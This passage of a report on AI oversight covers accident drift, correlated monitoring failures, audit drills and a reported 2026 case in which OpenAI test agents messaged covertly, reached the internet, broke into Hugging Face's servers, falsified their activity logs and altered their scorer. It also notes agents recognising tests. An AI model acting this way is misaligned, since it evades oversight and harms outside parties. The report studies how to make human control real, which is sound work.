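Designers can also reduce C, the loss a stop causes. A training run that saves its progress every few minutes loses little when it pauses, and an agent that loses only its network access can continue harmless work. Halving C roughly halves the probability at which stopping is worthwhile, so spending money on less disruptive stops lets an organisation act on weaker evidence.

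### How reasonable decisions lead to an accident

Links between levels that work well at first tend to weaken. Rasmussen, whose 1997 paper supplied the layers used in many oversight schemes, also explained why organisations move towards accidents without anyone choosing to. He pictured an organisation's daily work as a point that can move within three boundaries. If the point crosses one boundary, the organisation goes bankrupt; if it crosses another, the staff cannot cope with the workload; and if it crosses the third, there is an accident.

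Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to work to avoid exhaustion. Every day, these two pressures together push the work towards the boundary where accidents happen. People can feel bankruptcy and exhaustion approaching, because budgets tighten and shifts get harder, but they often cannot see the accident boundary until they have crossed it.

Several layers of protection can make it harder to notice that safety is eroding. If a team skips one of three checks, the other two usually prevent any harm, so skipping it looks like a harmless saving. People elsewhere may be skipping other checks for similar reasons, each assuming that the remaining ones still work.

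One of Rasmussen's cases was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open. It capsized within minutes, and 193 people died. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. The officer who had to make sure they were closed also had to be on the bridge for departure, and he had gone there because the company wanted ships to leave promptly. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge. Captains had asked for a warning light, but managers ashore had not fitted one. Under the company's standing orders, captains were to assume that the ship was ready for sea unless someone reported a problem.

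That last rule saved time on every crossing, but it also meant that the captain heard nothing whether everything was in order or nobody had checked.

Rasmussen doubted that more rules would solve the problem, because the same pressures would wear down the new ones too. He recommended making the boundary visible and helping people learn to cope near it. On the ferry, a light on the bridge would have made the boundary visible. At a company with a coding agent, managers could plot how many minutes reviewers have for each flagged action and mark the level below which reviewers began to miss faults in tests.

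Rasmussen's account is qualitative, so nobody can use it to calculate how far an organisation is from an accident. Much of its support comes from investigations of disasters, which leave out the organisations that made the same savings and came to no harm. Many savings are harmless. For each one, a manager can use the account to ask which other safeguard the saving relies on and whether anyone has checked that safeguard lately.

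### When every level misses the same problem

Suppose 10,000 problems arise, and the operational, organisational and societal levels each miss 10% of them. If their failures are independent, a problem gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, so about 10 problems get through.

Now suppose 5% of the problems are the kind that all three levels miss, while each level still misses 10% overall. All 500 of those problems get through. Among the other 9,500, each level misses about 5.3%, and between one and two get past all three. In total, about 501 problems (5%) get through, 50 times as many as before. Each level's miss rate is the same in both cases, so an inspector who examines one level at a time cannot tell the two cases apart.

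| Arrangement | Problems missed out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Three levels that fail independently | 10 |
| Three levels with a shared 5% blind spot | 501 |
| The same, plus a fourth level that misses 10% and has the same blind spot | 500 |
| The same three levels, plus a fourth that misses half of everything at random | 251 |
| Three levels, but the upper two know only what the first reports | At least 1,000 |

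A mediocre checker who looks at the work differently adds far more here than a good one with the usual blind spot. The last row describes a common arrangement, in which managers and regulators hear only about problems that an operator has noticed and reported. The three levels together then catch no more than the operator would alone.

Drift lets more problems through even without a blind spot. If people at each of three independent levels check a little less carefully because the other levels are there, and each level's miss rate rises from 10% to 20%, the number of problems that get past all three rises from 10 to 80 in every 10,000.

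Shared data is probably the easiest common cause of failure to overlook. If the radiologists, the hospital committee and the regulator all rely on the vendor's accuracy figures, an error in those figures misleads all three. To reduce this risk, the hospital can compare the tool's readings with confirmed diagnoses, and the regulator can draw its own sample of scans and take complaints directly from patients.

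The levels may also share tools. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that failures may become correlated when essential institutions depend on the same models, infrastructure or decision pipelines. For example, if a bank and its supervisor both bought the same fraud detection software, neither would see the frauds that the software cannot recognise. A second tool should come from another vendor or, better, work on another principle, such as a fixed rule that flags every transfer above a certain sum.

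A second tool helps only if it is running where it is needed. After the September escape, OpenAI found that its monitor had underestimated the seriousness of some other internet requests. According to Zinner, the company also had a separate detector for unusual traffic, but had configured it to exclude the environment where the escape happened.

Incentives are harder to separate than data or tools. Managers, safety staff and an outside auditor may all gain from an on-time launch, through a bonus, a promotion or next year's contract. It helps if one of them is paid by someone else or judged on the faults they find. Separation costs money and makes checkers disagree more often, and someone has to spend time settling those disagreements.

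### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A computer was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the operator, the company and the state.

The operator had been watching her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. The computer had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

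To prevent sudden braking for false alarms, they had also set the car to wait one second after it detected an emergency, and relied on the operator to act in the meantime. The audible warning came 0.2 seconds before impact. Calvert and colleagues cite research in which drivers took between 2 and 26 seconds to take over from an automated car.

Uber's managers had removed several protections. In late 2017 they had reduced the crew of each test car from two operators to one. They had also set Volvo's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving. Cameras in the cars recorded the operators, but the NTSB found that managers rarely checked the recordings. The company had no safety plan for its testing and no dedicated safety manager. The NTSB listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing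 causes, and traced all of them to an inadequate safety culture.

The Information later reported that Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving division, had emailed executives five days before the crash to warn that the test cars were routinely having accidents and that some operators lacked proper training. Companies need a rule about who must answer a warning like this and whether the cars stay on the road until they do.

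Arizona had invited companies to test automated cars but had no process for reviewing the safety of their plans beforehand. The NTSB also listed the state's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor. Federal guidance asked companies to publish assessments of their own safety but did not require them to. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. The state could have stopped them earlier, but it had no regular information that might have given it a reason to.

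According to these findings, every level relied on the operator. The designers expected her to cover the one-second delay, the managers expected her to stay alert without checking that she did, and the state expected the company to manage her. In the table's terms, the upper levels added almost nothing to what she caught, and people are known to lose vigilance on long, uneventful drives. Uber later made three changes that protect against a lapse by one person: it returned to two operators in each car, began to monitor their attention in real time, and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

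### The OpenAI incidents of May to July 2026

In the early summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing communicated with one another, reached the internet and eventually broke into other companies' systems, all without authorisation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble well before that.

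| Date | What people saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchange unauthorised messages, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July response did not know the significance of this |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a cybersecurity test whose agents were communicating and moving around the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
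| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff revoked credentials, rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to connect the agents with Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

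The intrusion into Hugging Face's systems began on 11 July, two weeks after the June alert and more than six weeks after the first sightings. People had ample time to intervene at both points, but nobody with authority understood what colleagues had seen.

At the operational level, people noticed the agents' behaviour at least twice and did not stop it. The technical report does not explain the advice of 27 June. A plausible reason is that the agents were being tested on their ability to break into computer systems, so signs of a break-in may have looked like part of the test. If so, staff needed a rule for stopping the test that did not depend on their interpretation, such as stopping it after any activity outside its boundary. In effect, the test continued unless someone made the case for stopping it.

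At the organisational level, the relevant information was never brought together. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders responsible for the July response were unaware of the agents' improvised message board and the significance of their communication. They treated the event as a security fault, repaired the service and restarted the tests two days later. The agents soon found a new way to communicate. OpenAI also concedes that such behaviour does not fit neatly into its traditional categories of safety or security incident. A report of it can therefore easily go unhandled, because the safety and security teams may each leave it to the other.

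OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of models in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate benefits from hindsight, because the company improved the monitors using what it had learned from the incident.

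There are also signs of the pressure that Rasmussen described. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees had warned executives months earlier, and that the executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time. Each executive may have had a defensible reason for meeting the schedule. Recognising the problem late probably also made it worse. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, and that this behaviour had increased during a run that contributed to the model mainly responsible.

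Nobody at the societal level learned of the incident until companies chose to publish. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, but the incident did not fall under California's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The state's law concentrates on catastrophic risks, which an analysis for the California State Assembly describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Europe's duty to report serious incidents applies once a model is on the market, and the model mainly responsible never was. Both sets of rules therefore apply too late to cover an event inside a laboratory.

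Information passed more successfully between companies. Hugging Face's announcement prompted OpenAI to get in touch, and evidence from both companies confirmed the connection. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations and found three similar incidents, then a fourth. If laboratories were legally required to share near misses with each other, such discoveries would depend less on goodwill.

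OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their investigation covered how the agents behaved but not the May sightings, the June advice or the decision to resume testing, so the public has mainly OpenAI's own account of the failures between its teams. OpenAI says it is still reviewing those failures and plans to specify who may pause an activity and who may approve restarting it.

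Whether staff will use the new routes depends partly on what they think happens to people who speak up. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, two of whom had worked on the investigation. They said in a public letter that the dismissals had left colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI said that all three had broken its rules on handling information, and did not link the dismissals to the incident or to their contact with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. But even justified dismissals can discourage reports if colleagues do not know the reasons. The company can check for this by comparing how many concerns staff raised before and after the dismissals.

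### Signs of a broken link

An inspector can find a broken link in ordinary records, often before an accident. Each of the signs below gives the inspector something specific to compare, but none is proof, since a quiet month may just mean that little went wrong.

| Sign | What may have happened | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| A busy system produces no escalations for months | Staff have stopped reporting, or treat silence as an all-clear | Overrides, complaints and repairs in the same months |
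| Every escalation ends with a decision to continue | Those who want to stop carry the whole burden of proof | The evidence that would have led to a stop, if anyone wrote it down |
| Staff close an incident as soon as the service works again | Nobody asked why the system behaved as it did | Later incidents with the same cause |
| Two teams each hold part of the story | No one has the job of combining their reports | Both teams' logs for the same dates |
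| Managers receive only averages | Clusters of serious errors disappear on the way up | A random sample of original cases |
| Temporary exceptions have no end date | Limits have loosened without a decision | The number of exceptions a year earlier |
| Operators cannot explain a limit | The limit came down without its reason | How often operators work around it |
| An outside review starts after the first warning | Reviewers could not examine why people missed it | The date on which anyone first saw the problem |

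A quick way to check whether the levels are linked is to take a fault that is now widely known and count the days from when someone first saw it until someone who understood it could order a stop. At OpenAI, about 55 days passed between the first sightings in late May and the discovery on 20 July.

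## Testing whether each level's authority is real

Until something goes wrong, nobody can count the days between the first sighting of a fault and the first chance to stop it. An auditor can look for the same gaps beforehand, but most of the evidence belongs to the organisation being audited. A regulator can demand the records, and a large customer or an insurer can refuse to do business without access to them. A journalist or a patients' group can only ask for them, but a refusal is worth publishing.

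Before starting, the auditor should write down which results would count as failure, much as medical researchers register a trial before running it. For each answer, the auditor should also note whether the organisation showed evidence or only described what it does.

### Five checks at each level

The procedure is the same at every level:

1. Name the person who holds the power.
2. Check what that person sees.
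3. Measure how long noticing, deciding and acting take.
4. Look for decisions that somebody changed.
5. Run a drill.

For the first check, the auditor can ask several people separately who could stop the system tonight. If the radiologist names the clinical lead, the clinical lead names the committee and the committee's chair names the vendor, the hospital probably has nobody who can stop it, whatever its policy says. The auditor should also ask who can overrule or dismiss the person who has the power to stop the system.

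In the second check, the auditor picks ten serious errors from the raw logs and traces how far up each one was reported. A committee that heard about seven of them has a usable view of the tool, but one that heard about none lacks that view, even if it received a reassuring average every month.

For the third check, the auditor takes past alerts and finds out when the first sign of each appeared, when somebody understood it, when a person with authority decided what to do, and when the decision took effect. The slowest case matters as much as the typical one, because a team that usually responds in 20 minutes but once took nine hours can't be relied on to prevent a harm that becomes irreversible within an hour. The times should come from a log that the monitored system cannot alter. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI falsified their own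 activity logs and changed the program that scored them.

Applied to the hospital's scan tool, the five checks might look like this.

| Check | Radiologist | Clinical lead | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder of the power | The radiologist on shift | The lead, and a deputy for every day of the rota | The official who can sign a withdrawal order |
| What they see | The scan itself as well as the tool's marks | Individual missed bleeds, by scanner and age group | Fault reports from hospitals as well as the vendor's summary |
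| Time taken | Minutes from opening the scan to a corrected report | Hours from a confirmed pattern of errors to suspension | Days from the first report to an order |
| Changed decisions | Readings the radiologist overrode, and whether they stayed overridden | Plans to extend the tool's use that the lead narrowed or refused | Approvals the regulator limited, refused or withdrew |
| Drill | A planted false reading | An unannounced suspension for one hour, with extra staff on standby | A test report sent to the duty officer on a Sunday |

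The last column is the hardest to fill in, because an outsider usually can't make a regulator or a court take part in a drill. Most of the evidence has to come from past cases. In the case of California's order against Waymo, for example, six days passed between the incident and the halt. If a regulator has never used a power, the auditor should say so and leave the entry blank.

### An owner, a date, a number and a stop

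Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a short standard for judging what an organisation says about its own controls. An adequate answer has four parts:

- an identifiable decision owner, meaning a person whom others can question afterwards, rather than a committee or a job title
- the date on which the arrangement came into force, or will do so
- a number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge or how long checking took
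- a stop that somebody has exercised, or tested while an independent observer watched, or else an honest statement that neither has happened

A hospital would meet the standard if it stated that Dr Lind has been able to suspend the scan tool since 1 March, that she changed five of the 14 decisions colleagues challenged last quarter, and that she suspended the tool in a 40-minute drill on 9 May while an inspector watched. The statement "Our governance committee can halt any system where appropriate" contains none of the four required parts. Rosenbacke and colleagues would accept an admission that nobody has yet stopped anything, and would prefer it to a description of a process. If an answer lacks any of the four parts, they want it published as a non-answer under the organisation's name.

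Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions in this way. That is a reason to doubt any claim that the standard makes organisations safer, and they offer no trial of it. It is less of a reason to doubt the standard as a test, since anyone can check a name, a date and a number. The standard's main gap is that it does not check whether the information people receive is accurate. Dr Lind could satisfy all four parts while receiving misleading error figures, so the auditor still needs the second check.

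Organisations are most likely to volunteer how often they have stopped something, but this is a poor measure of real authority. Many stops may mean that supervisors are vigilant, or that bad plans keep getting past everyone until the last moment. Suppose one laboratory halted six training runs last year after they had started, while another halted one but altered 15 plans after colleagues objected. The first has the higher count, but the second changed course while it was still easy to do so. An organisation can also inflate its count by halting runs that nobody cares about.

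Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore put more weight on the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, before anyone needed to order a stop. A change shows that a challenge reached someone who could act on it while the decision was still open. The auditor also needs to know how many challenges were made. If each challenge had a 10% chance of changing the decision, the chance of 40 challenges all failing would be only about 1.5%, so a record of 40 challenges and no changes is strong evidence that challenging decisions achieves very little.

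This number can be inflated as well. A team may ask for more computing power than it wants so that it can give some up, or count a reworded sentence as a change. The auditor should read a sample of the changes and check whether each one altered the risk.

Approvals may also jump after an organisation weakens the person whose job is to object. For four centuries the Catholic Church employed an official, the devil's advocate, to argue against each proposed saint. Pope John Paul II took away the office's power in 1983 and went on to canonise more people than his predecessors of the previous five centuries combined. The extra canonisations may not have been mistakes, and a pope who wanted more saints might have canonised them anyway. An auditor who sees a similar jump at a company should look closely at what the company approved afterwards.

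### Writing the arrangement down

An auditor can work faster if the organisation has already described who oversees what. Gaube and colleagues provide a template for this description, covering the architecture of oversight (the people and things in place) and the process (how information and interventions pass between them). The architecture has two layers, one for the task the AI system performs and one for its oversight. Each layer has four components: the task, the technology, the people and the organisation around them.

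The table applies those components to the company with a coding agent. This report adds the last column for the auditor, because a description alone doesn't prove that the authority is real.

| Component | The company's entry | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Change and test booking software, at the risk of deleting customers' records | Incidents that fit none of the listed risks |
| AI system | The agent, its model version and its permissions | The permissions in force today |
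| People doing the task | Developers who give the agent work | Whether they know what it may do without asking |
| Organisation of the task | Release rules and deadlines | Releases that skipped a rule |
| Oversight task | Keep irreversible errors out of live data | Errors that reached live data |
| Oversight technology | A monitor that flags 5% of actions | Faults in a sample of unflagged actions |
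| Oversight personnel | Six reviewers, and a manager with a deputy | The rota, and results from planted errors |
| Oversight organisation | Ten minutes for each flagged action, and suspension by the head of engineering | Actual review times, and the time a drill took |

The last two columns are most useful where they disagree. If the entry gives reviewers ten minutes but the logs show four, the company has either outgrown its arrangement or never followed it.

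Manheim and Homewood outline a maturity model for the same purpose, adapted from Microsoft's model for responsible AI. Microsoft's has five levels: latent, emerging, developing, realising and leading. These range from having almost no practices in place to applying them consistently and continuing to improve them. This kind of scale suits an organisation that is just starting, because it shows what to improve next instead of just giving a failing result.

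An average rating can hide a fatal gap. A company with excellent documents, good training and no one authorised to halt the agent could still receive a middling average. The auditor should therefore report the lowest rating among the things that control depends on, not the average. Institutional theorists have long observed that organisations adopt structures that make them look legitimate while their daily work bypasses those structures. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite this as the reason to ask for evidence that somebody has used a control.

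### Planted errors

The most direct test of reviewers is to plant errors and count how many they catch. Suppose the coding agent's reviewers see 12,000 flagged actions over 60 working days, and the auditor plants 40 faulty ones among them. A separate program blocks any planted action that a reviewer approves, so none does damage. The reviewers catch 26 of the 40, or 65%.

With so few errors, chance could have shifted the result substantially in either direction. The 95% interval, the range of true catch rates reasonably compatible with the result, is roughly 50% to 78%.

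That is enough to reject some claims the company might make to customers, such as that its reviewers catch 90% of faults. If they did, a result this bad would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. The company should also expect between 22 and 50 of every 100 errors like the planted ones to get past the reviewers, and should have another safeguard for those.

The result does not show whether the team is improving or declining. If the reviewers catch 30 out of 40 next year, the rise from 65% to 75% could easily be luck. A test with 160 planted errors and the same catch rate would narrow the interval to about 57% to 72%, but would take more of the reviewers' time.

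The interval also does not account for a poor choice of planted faults. Suppose half were obvious and half subtle, and the reviewers caught 19 of the 20 obvious ones but only seven of the 20 subtle ones. The overall 65% would then reflect the auditor's mix of faults more than the reviewers' ability. Their catch rate on subtle faults would be 35%, with an interval from 18% to 57%. Since automatic checks tend to remove obvious faults first, the lower figure may be closer to the catch rate in real work. The overall interval also assumes that the 14 misses were independent. If one exhausted reviewer made ten of them, the remedy is to change the rota, and the whole team's catch rate is less certain than the interval suggests.

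Planting many errors at once can also raise the score, because people who have just found a fault look harder for the next. Spreading 40 planted errors over three months helps reduce this effect. The auditor should also count the correct actions that reviewers wrongly reject, since these are errors too. If 1% of actions are faulty and a team catches 65% of those, review reduces the total number of errors only if the team rejects fewer than about 0.66% of the correct actions.

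Even a perfect score would show only that reviewers notice errors. To test their authority, the auditor can plant several faults with the same cause and check whether anyone tells the manager and whether the manager then restricts the agent.

Known incidents can serve the same purpose when an organisation searches its records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search for break-ins by its models found only three of the four because it missed a batch of records. Staff came across the batch in August while gathering material for the evaluation group METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, and its model Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

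Finding all four incidents is reassuring but weak evidence, since it is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 40%. The same partner built the tests that produced all four, so the search might do worse on other kinds of incidents.

### A halt that waits for permission

A drill tests whether someone who has noticed a problem can get the system stopped, which planted errors do not test. In a hypothetical drill, the auditor agrees the exercise with one director, who can call it off. A harmless test agent on an isolated copy of the company's data then starts acting as though it had escaped its limits.

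| Time on Sunday | What happens | Minutes elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | The monitor raises an alert | 0 |
| 02:22 | The engineer on call opens it | 12 |
| 02:31 | The engineer decides that the agent must stop, and finds that only the head of engineering may order it | 21 |
| 02:40 | The head of engineering is on a flight, and the deputy on the list left the company in March | 30 |
| 05:40 | The engineer reaches the chief technology officer | 210 |
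| 05:52 | The chief technology officer gives the order, and the agent stops 20 seconds later | 222 |

The technical halt worked almost perfectly, and the company could truthfully advertise a 20-second shutdown time. But the agent ran for 3 hours and 42 minutes, long enough to take more than 600 actions at a rate of 4,000 a day. For about 90% of that time, the engineer already knew it had to stop.

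A simple remedy is to give the engineer on call the right to halt the agent, while someone more senior can keep the right to restart it. The company should then repeat the drill at another awkward hour, without warning, and include the restart. If the agent comes back with the same permissions before anybody has found the cause, the halt has only paused it.

One failed drill is enough to justify a repair, because it proves that the failure can happen, but one successful drill shows only that the arrangement worked with those people on that occasion.

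### Time to build and time to check

A drill measures a response to an emergency. With frontier models, it also matters whether, over a longer period, the people who examine new systems can keep pace with the people who build them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that laboratories publish the time to build and the time to check for every new generation. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review whose scope the team set in advance. The review covers what the system can now do, what nobody should trust it with, and what remains unexplained.

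They call the second number "time to check" rather than "time to understand" because a review with a fixed scope ends, while the effort to understand may not. Even a review that finishes on schedule can reach the wrong conclusion.

Checking a model may take longer than building it. The danger is "review debt", in which a laboratory trains or releases the next generation before anyone has properly assessed the important questions left by the last. Suppose a laboratory has a new model ready every 60 days and its one review team needs 75 days for each. The first review ends 75 days after its model is ready, the second 90 days after and the third 105 days after. The team would not begin on the fifth model until the day the sixth was ready. A second team would clear the queue, but it might start on one model without knowing what the first team was about to find in its predecessor.

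Each laboratory would therefore also publish, in advance, a rule stating what it must finish before its next major step. The clocks show pressure building, and the rule determines when that pressure requires a pause. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that the rule only moves the judgement elsewhere, since somebody still has to define the conditions and decide whether the laboratory has met them. They mention quarantine as a precedent. Ports once made ships wait outside the harbour for forty days because checking them took longer than sailing.

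They expect laboratories to manipulate both numbers as soon as the numbers matter. A laboratory could start timing the building work late, or define the review so narrowly that it ends early and leaves out the difficult questions. They want an outside supervisor to measure both times from raw logs, time each stage of building separately, and publish any change in the definitions. Until such a supervisor exists, the laboratory would have to time itself and disclose that it is doing so. Self-reported times would still be of some use, because a trend over several generations is harder to manipulate than a single figure.

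### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic in 2026 shows what an outside check can achieve with good access but no power to stop anything. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued in eight claims that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that their developers did not intend. It claimed, for instance, that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that Anthropic was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour. It also listed reasons why it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

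In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public one. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. The reviewers changed some wording after Anthropic's comments but none of their conclusions.

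Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but their reasons differed. They relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The examples withheld from the public also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

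These findings are consistent with each other. A bridge that has carried only bicycles may be safe for bicycles even if the engineer's report on its strength is poor, but such a report gives no good reason to let lorries across.

Jurkovic and colleagues could respond only by publishing. They had no power to require better monitoring, demand the underlying records or hold back a model, and they could publish only because Anthropic chose not to prevent it.

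METR's access has since improved. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that on 15 October Anthropic announced it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors, along with company hardware and desks. Anthropic also gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis. By the standard of Rosenbacke and colleagues, the arrangement has a date but still gives METR no power to stop.

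The first results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The review came out 16 weeks after the date it covers. METR's check took less time than that, because the 16 weeks include the time Anthropic took to write its report, but anyone hoping to act on the finding would have had to wait the full 16 weeks.

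METR's better access did not give the public much more to examine. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of not helping other developers. METR could say which findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it was and was not able to discuss. Other auditors should copy this practice. Readers still have to take METR's word for the conclusion, which makes METR's own independence more important.

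SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks independence and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. SE Gyges points out that accountants with such ties would probably have to decline an audit.

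The objection about authority is correct. The objection about independence is a fair warning, but METR's published record is evidence against the idea that it simply protects Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) had already concluded that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Nobody has yet seen how METR would act if a finding threatened an important release, which would test its independence much more than writing a critical review.

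It is difficult to tell whether these challenges changed any decisions. Anthropic found an incident it had missed while collecting records for METR, so outside scrutiny had some effect even without the power to stop anything. Anthropic also says it has changed its threshold for automated AI research, and how it governs and reviews its risk reports, since the previous report. METR's criticism may have prompted some of these changes, or Anthropic may have planned them anyway. A record of who objected, what they said and what changed as a result would settle the question.

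### Passing the test without the authority

An organisation can do well in an audit and still have little control, sometimes without meaning to deceive anyone. Announced drills are the most common example. If the company with the coding agent had known the date of its drill, the head of engineering would have been at a desk with a phone switched on, someone would have corrected the list of deputies, and the halt might have taken four minutes. Announced drills are good for training, but the auditor should record only unannounced drills as evidence, and should ask when staff learned of each.

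Overrides can appear in a log but have no lasting effect. Suppose radiologists overrode the scan tool 50 times in a month, but 18 of those readings reverted to the tool's version when the hospital's systems synchronised overnight. The log would still show 50 overrides. The auditor has to trace a sample of overrides to the final patient record and find out who or what reversed any that did not last. A supervisor may legitimately restore the tool's reading for a stated medical reason, but doing so to meet a target for agreement with the tool takes away the radiologist's authority.

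Sometimes a genuine objection is recorded only after the decision. The file then shows dissent that could not have changed the outcome. Comparing the times of the objection and the approval usually reveals this, provided that the times come from the system and not from whoever wrote the minutes.

A power to stop may also depend on a condition that is never met. A laboratory could let a supervisor block any training run above a certain amount of computing power, then set that amount higher than anything it plans to use. The auditor can apply the rule to the past two years and count how often it would have allowed a stop. If it never would have, and those years included serious incidents, the supervisor has no real authority. Access rights are also ineffective when their exceptions have grown to cover the records that matter.

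Unlike most audited systems, an AI agent may recognise that it is being tested. It may then obey an order to stop during the test but behave differently in ordinary work. The auditor should therefore make test cases as realistic as possible and compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real cases. A halt that cuts off the agent's access works even if the agent recognises the test.

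## Changing the arrangement as automation increases

After a clean audit, the team that runs a system usually asks to drop a check, add a permission or take on harder cases. Someone then has to decide whether the system's record supports the change, and whether the organisation could reverse it if it went badly. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people give control away "one delegation at a time", rather than having AI take it from them. Most of these delegations look reasonable, so each needs its own decision.

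### Steps forward and steps back

Before loosening control, an organisation should write down what evidence would justify the change, who approves it, what would be grounds for reversing it, and which staff, skills and equipment must stay in place so that it can be reversed.

Each step should change only one thing. Suppose a hospital extends its scan tool to children, stops second readings and installs a new version of the software in the same month. If missed bleeds then rise, nobody can tell which change to undo.

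Evidence for increasing automation has to fit the conditions of the next step. While a physician approves every prescription, the record shows what the system proposes, but not how patients fare without that approval. Evidence also goes out of date when the system changes. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a scientific panel set up by the UN, which warned that stopping OpenAI's summer incidents gave no assurance about more capable systems. A new model should therefore start again at an earlier step, though it may move up faster if it does well.

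The level that set a limit should approve any loosening of it, though the team that wants the change can gather the evidence. The person on duty should be able to return to the previous arrangement on suspicion alone. It also helps to give every loosened arrangement an end date, so that it lapses unless somebody renews it with recent evidence.

### Keeping a way back

Returning to an earlier level of automation can take years if the staff who did the work have to be replaced, even though the setting itself can be changed in seconds. Suppose a benefits office automates 600 claims a day that officers used to handle in 20 minutes each. Handling them manually again would take 200 hours a day, or 34 officers working 6 productive hours each. If the office has kept eight officers, they can handle 144 claims a day, and the backlog grows by 456. That may be tolerable if only 120 claims a day come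 from people who cannot wait for the money, and if the office can identify those claims without the software. With four officers, the office could not handle even the urgent claims, and its managers would hesitate to suspend the system however bad its errors were.

The officers also have to stay good at the work, and the results of the colonoscopy studies differ enough on skill loss that the office should measure it. Mitchell and colleagues describe a problem that develops more slowly, which is that people who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skills to do it without AI. If the only people who can do the work manually learned it before automation, the office will lose the ability to return to manual work as they retire.

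Organisations can rebuild a lost skill if they notice the loss in time. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite positioning seemed to make it unnecessary, and brought the subject back in 2015 because an enemy might disrupt the satellites. A benefits office can find out sooner whether its remaining staff can still work without the software by having them process a day's claims by hand every few months. The exercise may also reveal a paper form that no longer matches the law, or records that only the software can open.

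### The acne pilot in Utah

In October 2026 the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The system can choose only from a preapproved set of treatments, which excludes oral drugs.

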